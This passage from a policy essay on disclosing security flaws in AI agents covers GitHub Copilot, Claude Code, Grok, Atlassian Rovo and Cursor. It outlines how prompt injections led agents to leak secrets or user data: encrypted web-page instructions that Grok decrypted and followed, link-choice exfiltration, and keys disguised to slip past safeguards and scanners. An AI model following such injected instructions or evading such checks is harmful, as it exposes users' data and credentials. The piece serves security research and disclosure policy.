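GitHub had put more defences around its agent than the other two had. It removed secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for anything that looked like a token, and used a firewall to restrict outgoing traffic. Guan got past all of these, partly because the firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub. GitHub first closed his report, saying that the issue was already known and that it had been unable to reproduce the attack. He replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to keep commands away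 from those secrets. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026, but still called the problem a known "architectural limitation".

His reply was good. A company that builds a filter to protect a secret evidently has a policy against outsiders getting it, and the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes breaking such a policy, even an unwritten one.

The three companies accepted Guan's reports and paid for them, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, according to The Next Web.

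### What a notice could have told users

Suppose a developer installed Claude Code Security Review in a project before November 2025 and pinned it, which means setting GitHub to keep using that exact version so that an update can't change the tool unexpectedly. The project would not receive Anthropic's fix, and its security scanner would not flag the old version, because scanners rely on published records to recognise vulnerable versions.

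Upgrading would have only partly fixed the flaw, so the more useful part of a notice would have been advice on setting up the agent. Guan recommends giving an agent only the tools and secrets its job requires, which a project can do without waiting for the vendor. Maintainers also had reason to look for past attacks. In the Claude case, stolen secrets could end up in a workflow log, which few people read, instead of in a visible comment. A maintainer who hasn't heard of the attack won't search old logs or replace keys.

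People were already trying this kind of attack. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw injection attempts in public projects that used AI workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker asked an agent for a harmless-sounding feature that would have added malicious code to a documentation site. Microsoft believed the attacker was testing on a copy of a real project. These attempts don't establish that anyone stole secrets with Guan's method.

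The vendors have a reasonable defence on some points. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, the copies of a project that outsiders usually use to propose changes. An outsider could therefore steal secrets through a pull request only if the project had loosened this setting. Anthropic did update its documentation. GitHub runs Copilot Agent itself, so its customers have no old version to replace. A vendor could also argue that a notice about a limitation it hasn't removed would mainly help attackers, although that argument became much weaker once Guan had published.

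Anthropic's statement that the tool wasn't hardened is more difficult to assess. If Anthropic never promised that the tool could safely read hostile text, then Guan didn't show that it broke a promise. But a tool that reviews strangers' code has to read text that may be hostile, and if it can't do that safely while it has access to secrets, its users need a more prominent warning than a section in the documentation.

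Anthropic had published a record for a related flaw in Claude Code, its general coding tool, two months before Guan's report. The tool was supposed to ask the user before reading a file and sending its contents over the network, but its list of safe commands was too broad, so an attacker who could get text into the model's input could bypass this check. According to the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), users on automatic updates already had the fix. So Anthropic was willing to publish even when most users had nothing to do. The difference may be that Claude Code had a confirmation step that failed, whereas the review tool had none.

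### A sandbox that was off

In May 2026 Guan made a similar complaint about Claude Code's network sandbox, which limits which servers the tool can contact. He had found that a malformed server name could get past the limit. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate, assigned no CVE identifier and left the flaw out of its release notes.

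Anthropic replied that its own staff had found the flaw first. It had put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. The dates support Anthropic's claim to credit, but Guan's complaint on behalf of users is still valid, because hardly anyone learns about a security flaw by reading code changes.

An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did get an identifier, CVE-2025-66479. A setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it. But the record named a software library inside Claude Code, and Guan pointed out that most of the tool's users don't know the library exists. A team that relied on the setting would have had to recognise the library's name to learn that its protection had been off for more than five weeks.

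Neither sandbox flaw is a prompt injection, but a company relies on sandboxes like this one to keep its data from leaking when an injection succeeds. If the sandbox fails and nobody tells the company, the company may keep giving the agent secrets it would otherwise have withheld.

### Bargury's argument

In April 2025 the security researcher Michael Bargury questioned whether prompt injections should be reported privately and published later, as Guan had done and as many researchers would consider responsible. His mbgsec post, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, starts from the premise that vendors can't fix prompt injection, because when they block one prompt another turns up, often on the same day. He concludes that private reporting protects nobody and that calling the flaw "fixed" makes defenders less careful.

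Bargury thinks a successful injection demonstrates a trade-off that the vendor has made. An agent that can do more for its user can also do more for an attacker who takes control of it. Customers need to see what could go wrong before they can decide how much power to give an agent, and he doubts that vendors will hold back risky features without public pressure.

He would treat injections like malware. When researchers find a new malicious program, they share its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that everyone's security software can recognise it. They don't report each one privately to Microsoft or Apple, because any general-purpose operating system can run harmful programs. Nobody claims that blocking one hash fixes malware in general.

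Anthropic's first response to Guan fits this description rather well. It blocked a single command when an attacker could use others, which is close to putting one hash on a blocklist. Google added extra warnings to the system prompt, which a better-worded injection might also overcome.

Sharing the text of an injection works less well than sharing a malware hash. A hash lets defenders recognise a malicious program without giving anyone the program, but the text of an injection is the attack itself, and anyone can copy it. A company can also load a hash into its own security software, while the user of a hosted assistant can't install a filter for hostile emails. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by publishing what happened without the working text, which would still tell customers what the agent can do to them.

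Private examples also have some value to a vendor even when each one protects few people, because researchers' reports can supply the realistic attacks needed to train injection classifiers. That is a reason to send examples to vendors, but it hardly justifies delaying publication while a vendor trains on them.

Bargury makes a considerable exception for mistakes in an agent's architecture. He accepts that researchers should report these, since vendors sometimes take risks without realising it. "When a vulnerability can be fixed, disclosure helps", he writes. His position is close to that of Joseph Thacker, who tells bounty hunters to report what the application lets an injected model do. Guan's reports fit this advice because they concerned an agent's access to commands and secrets.

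### Routes that a private report can close

Microsoft provided a good example of such a report two weeks after Guan's post. Anthropic had built a sandbox for another GitHub tool, Claude Code Action, to keep secrets away from the commands it ran. Microsoft found that the agent's tool for reading files worked outside this sandbox. In a lab test, a prompt injection made the agent read a secret key and disguise it so that neither the model's safeguards nor GitHub's scanner blocked the leak.

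Microsoft reported this to Anthropic on 29 April 2026. By 5 May Anthropic had released a version in which the file-reading tool refused to open the sensitive files. Microsoft then published the details and advice for maintainers. Secrecy during those six days kept a working method from attackers while Anthropic's engineers made a specific change to the tool. Maintainers who upgraded were safer regardless of how the model responded to the next injection.

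The other example is an attack on Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which Willison described in July 2026. A malicious site got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer, one letter at a time, by choosing which links to open. Anthropic closed this route by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. It paid no bounty, saying its staff had already found the problem.

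Such repairs leave other routes of attack open. In August 2026, researchers from Novee presented more flaws in coding agents at the Black Hat security conference, having attacked the vendors' own GitHub projects in their default configurations. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single malicious GitHub issue let them run code through Claude Code and steal credentials. Anthropic released several patches during the disclosure and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google gave the flaw in its Gemini CLI the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and changed which projects the tool trusts when nobody is there to approve its actions. OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow and documented a file that could carry an attacker's instructions from one stage to the next, but other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed.

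This sequence gives Bargury some support, since Claude's coding agents on GitHub needed repairs in November, in May and again by August. It also suggests that the vendors had become more willing to make deeper changes and publish a record. But the August flaws may have been too serious to handle quietly, because attackers could have used them to reach the users of the vendors' own software.

### Publishing while the attack still works

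In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, who had reported the image leaks of 2023, published a finding almost every day under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts on about fifteen named products, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Google's Jules, Amazon Q and Windsurf. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) called the first half of the series "fantastic and horrifying".

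In his introduction to the series, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), Rehberger explains that vendors had fixed many of the flaws after private reports. He also wanted to draw attention to vendors who hadn't responded, and to get vendors to assess and fix reports faster. Two of the post titles describe a flaw as fixed, and another two include CVE identifiers. A month of daily posts puts pressure on the whole industry, which a single report can't do, but it also leaves readers to work out which attacks still succeed.

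Adversa AI published its report on Grok, xAI's assistant, while the attack still worked. The attacker put instructions on a web page, encrypted so that a filter couldn't read them. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its own code tool, followed them, and sent out the user's name, rough location, subscription level and the prompts from the conversation. According to *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), Adversa AI reported this to xAI on 3 June 2026 and got no reply to its reminders of 4 and 10 August. Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on 19 August and published the next day, leaving out the working text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), citing Ars Technica, also reported that Grok was still leaking data.

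xAI had turned down similar reports before. Rehberger answered its questions about injection flaws in Grok for several weeks in 2024, and xAI then closed all of his reports as "Informational", as he recounts in a passage quoted in Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*.

PromptArmor had a similar experience with Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira. Atlassian's agent, Rovo, could follow instructions in an uploaded file and send a company's tickets and documents to an attacker by opening a web address that contained them. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May, according to its *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the researchers, then sent nothing more for over two months despite several reminders.

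This case strongly supports publishing. Atlassian lets administrators turn off web search for Rovo, and a cautious administrator might have done so to prevent this sort of leak. The attack still worked, because the setting didn't remove the tool that opens web addresses. Customers who had relied on the setting could learn this only from Atlassian or the researchers. Once they knew, they could keep sensitive documents away from Rovo or stop using it.

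Mindgard's dispute with Cursor is a useful comparison because it was unrelated to prompt injection. On Windows, the coding tool would run a program with a particular name if it found one in the folder of a project the user had opened, so an attacker could put a malicious program there. Engineers know how to fix this completely, by stopping the tool from looking for programs in the project folder.

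According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and at first got no confirmation. Cursor's security chief later explained that an automated step had failed and invited Mindgard to join a private bug bounty. Mindgard's new report was closed as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne, which handled the reports, reopened the case, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard heard nothing more and published on 14 July 2026. It told companies how to block the program and advised other users to open unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment.

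| Finder and product | Prompt injection? | Time from report to publication | Vendor's response | State when published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, about fifteen products | Mostly | Varied | Some fixed the flaw, some didn't answer | Some fixed, some open |
| Adversa AI, Grok | Yes | 78 days | Acknowledged, then silent | Open |
| PromptArmor, Rovo | Yes | More than two months | Case number and thanks, then silent | Open |
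| Mindgard, Cursor | No | 211 days | Closed, reopened, then silent | Open |

In the Grok, Rovo and Cursor cases, the researchers could name a specific change that would have helped. Adversa wanted Grok to ask before contacting a new address with data from the conversation, and Rovo could have refused to open addresses the agent had put together. Cursor's flaw stayed open the longest, and it involved no injection. So the difficulty of fixing language models doesn't explain why these flaws stayed open.

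The researchers stood to gain from publicity, since Adversa, PromptArmor and Mindgard all sell AI security products or services. Adversa's report ends by recommending a platform that it says blocks the attack. The reports also give only one side of private correspondence with the vendors. The commercial interest is a reason to be careful with claims about how dangerous a flaw is or which product stops it. It matters less for the dates and for whether the attack works, because the vendors could easily have contradicted those claims.

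A vendor's silence can have several causes. Cursor's first failure was apparently an accident. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest fear of lawsuits as another cause, drawing on legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could later help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were discussing jailbreaks, but a written admission that an assistant leaks mail would be at least as useful to a plaintiff. They offer no evidence that this motive played a part in any particular case.

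### When the model belongs to another company

If the email assistant runs on another company's model, the researcher should first tell the assistant's vendor, which can close the leak. She also has good reason to tell the model's maker, because other assistants built on the model may follow the same message, and the maker could use the message in training. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls such flaws "transferable", since a flaw in one AI system often turns up in similar ones.

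She can't count on either company to tell the other. The CVE Program requires a company to notify its supplier only when both of them assign identifiers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that organisations don't share reports by default. A person who finds a flaw in several products therefore has to report it to each vendor separately. Guan did this and got three different answers to essentially the same finding.

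The forms differ a great deal. MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems has 53 fields, while OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Most forms have a field for the model's name but none for other details that developers need. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or products such as Cursor. An injection that works in one of these may fail in another, because each combines the model with different instructions, tools and filters. If someone reports only that "Claude" leaked a user's mail, Anthropic may not be able to tell whether the problem is in its own product or someone else's.

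Scope rules can keep a vendor from hearing about an attack. Adversa used the same encryption trick, which was stealing data from users of another assistant, to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content instead. It didn't report this to Google, whose programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the trick worked much less often on Gemini, but Adversa couldn't tell whether Google had changed its filters or its model.

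Confidentiality agreements can have the same effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the jailbreak bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic don't clearly permit participants to tell a second vendor about a method that also works on its model. Anthropic has since opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. Anyone can take part without such an agreement and tell other affected vendors. People reporting injections need that freedom at least as much, because the company that can close the leak often didn't make the model.

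Telling more companies about a flaw increases the risk that the details get out before all the products are safe. If one vendor can close a leak in a week, it makes sense to tell that vendor first and the rest soon afterwards. But if a new way of wording injections works on many models, no single vendor's fix would protect everyone, so there is less to gain from waiting.

Disclosure is also harder for GitHub projects, because the maintainers who give an agent its tools and secrets are often the ones who can reduce the danger. A researcher can't write to thousands of maintainers in private, so only a public notice will reach them.

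### Shared reports and legal protection

Longpre and Appel's post summarises proposals by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. They want researchers to use a standard flaw report that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy it violates. When the flaw is in a model's output, researchers should also measure how often the flaw occurs and include the result in the report.

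For prompt injection, a measured success rate would be more useful than the 50% rule in OpenAI's safety bounty. A report that an injection worked in 12 of 100 attempts, under stated conditions, would let OpenAI judge the danger for itself. It would also give OpenAI a baseline for checking whether a later change helped, which is important when the fix is only partial.

The proposal also calls for legal protection for researchers. Terms of service often ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a strict reading could cover ordinary security research. Companies would commit not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher had broken their rules for testing. In his dispute with GitHub, Guan persuaded the company to reopen his report by working backwards from Copilot's compressed code to the filter inside it. GitHub paid him, but a researcher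 more worried about legal action might have left the report closed.

The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. It would receive reports, pass them to model makers, application developers, hosting services and government agencies, and tell the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. This would supply the missing end date. A vendor that needed more time to improve its model would have to justify the extension to the center rather than to the researcher, and couldn't keep the flaw secret indefinitely by saying nothing.

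FLARE-AI now provides some of this. Longpre and colleagues built the open-source form after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has six required fields, shows further questions only when they apply, and can send a single report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Researchers can also download the report and send it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the tool has been able to pass submissions directly to CERT/CC since its release in July 2026.

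A better reporting form still can't make a vendor act. Atlassian and xAI both acknowledged the reports they received, so the researchers had evidently sent them to the right place. But the researchers had no one with the standing to demand an answer, and FLARE-AI can help with that only if CERT/CC or another coordinator takes up the case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to take part.

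### Too many reports

Researchers are asking for faster answers while vendors have more reports to read than ever. AI tools can now find flaws and write them up with little effort, but they also produce convincing descriptions of flaws that don't exist. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum the CVE Program held on the subject on 30 July 2026. Participants described duplicates, false positives and reports so long that a genuine finding was hard to assess. Many said their workload was difficult to sustain.

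Some of the extra reports are good. According to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*, Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, compared with about $17 million to 344 the year before. The average per researcher fell from roughly $49,000 to $36,000, but Microsoft wouldn't have paid over 200 more people if all the extra reports had been worthless. In the same week, Apple limited how many reports a researcher can file, and Google changed how much it pays for them.

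Google went further and froze its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. The freeze affects projects such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. According to Markovic, Google still handles product vulnerability reports that arrived before that date and may accept some new ones through its cloud bounty. It asks researchers to try its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects.

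This congestion probably affects injection reports more than most, because they can take many attempts to confirm. An overworked reviewer who tries an attack twice and sees nothing may close the report. GitHub first said it couldn't reproduce Guan's attack, then accepted that he was right.

Duplicate reports discourage researchers even when the vendor handles them honestly, because the researcher gets no money and usually cannot check the vendor's claim. At the forum, Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom said that organisations find flaws internally and then receive the same ones from outsiders months later. This makes Anthropic's answers about the sandbox and the web-fetching tool more believable. In the sandbox case, the public code change also allowed Guan and everyone else to compare the dates.

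Speakers at the forum asked for short reports with a working demonstration and, where possible, a proposed fix. Microsoft's work on Claude Code Action is a fair model of how to use AI to prepare such reports. Its researchers first let an AI model search for flaws by itself and got nothing useful in an hour. They then gave the model the tool's code, directed its search and checked what it found. They reported to Anthropic a specific gap that its engineers could close within a week.

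The delays make it harder to agree on an end date. Daniel Larson of CISA warned the forum that overloaded suppliers may struggle to confirm a flaw within the usual disclosure period. Publishing on schedule may then expose users of a vendor that was working through its queue in good faith. But if the researcher keeps extending the deadline, those users remain uninformed while attackers use the same AI tools to look for the flaw. Google has promised an update on its open-source programme in the first quarter of 2027.
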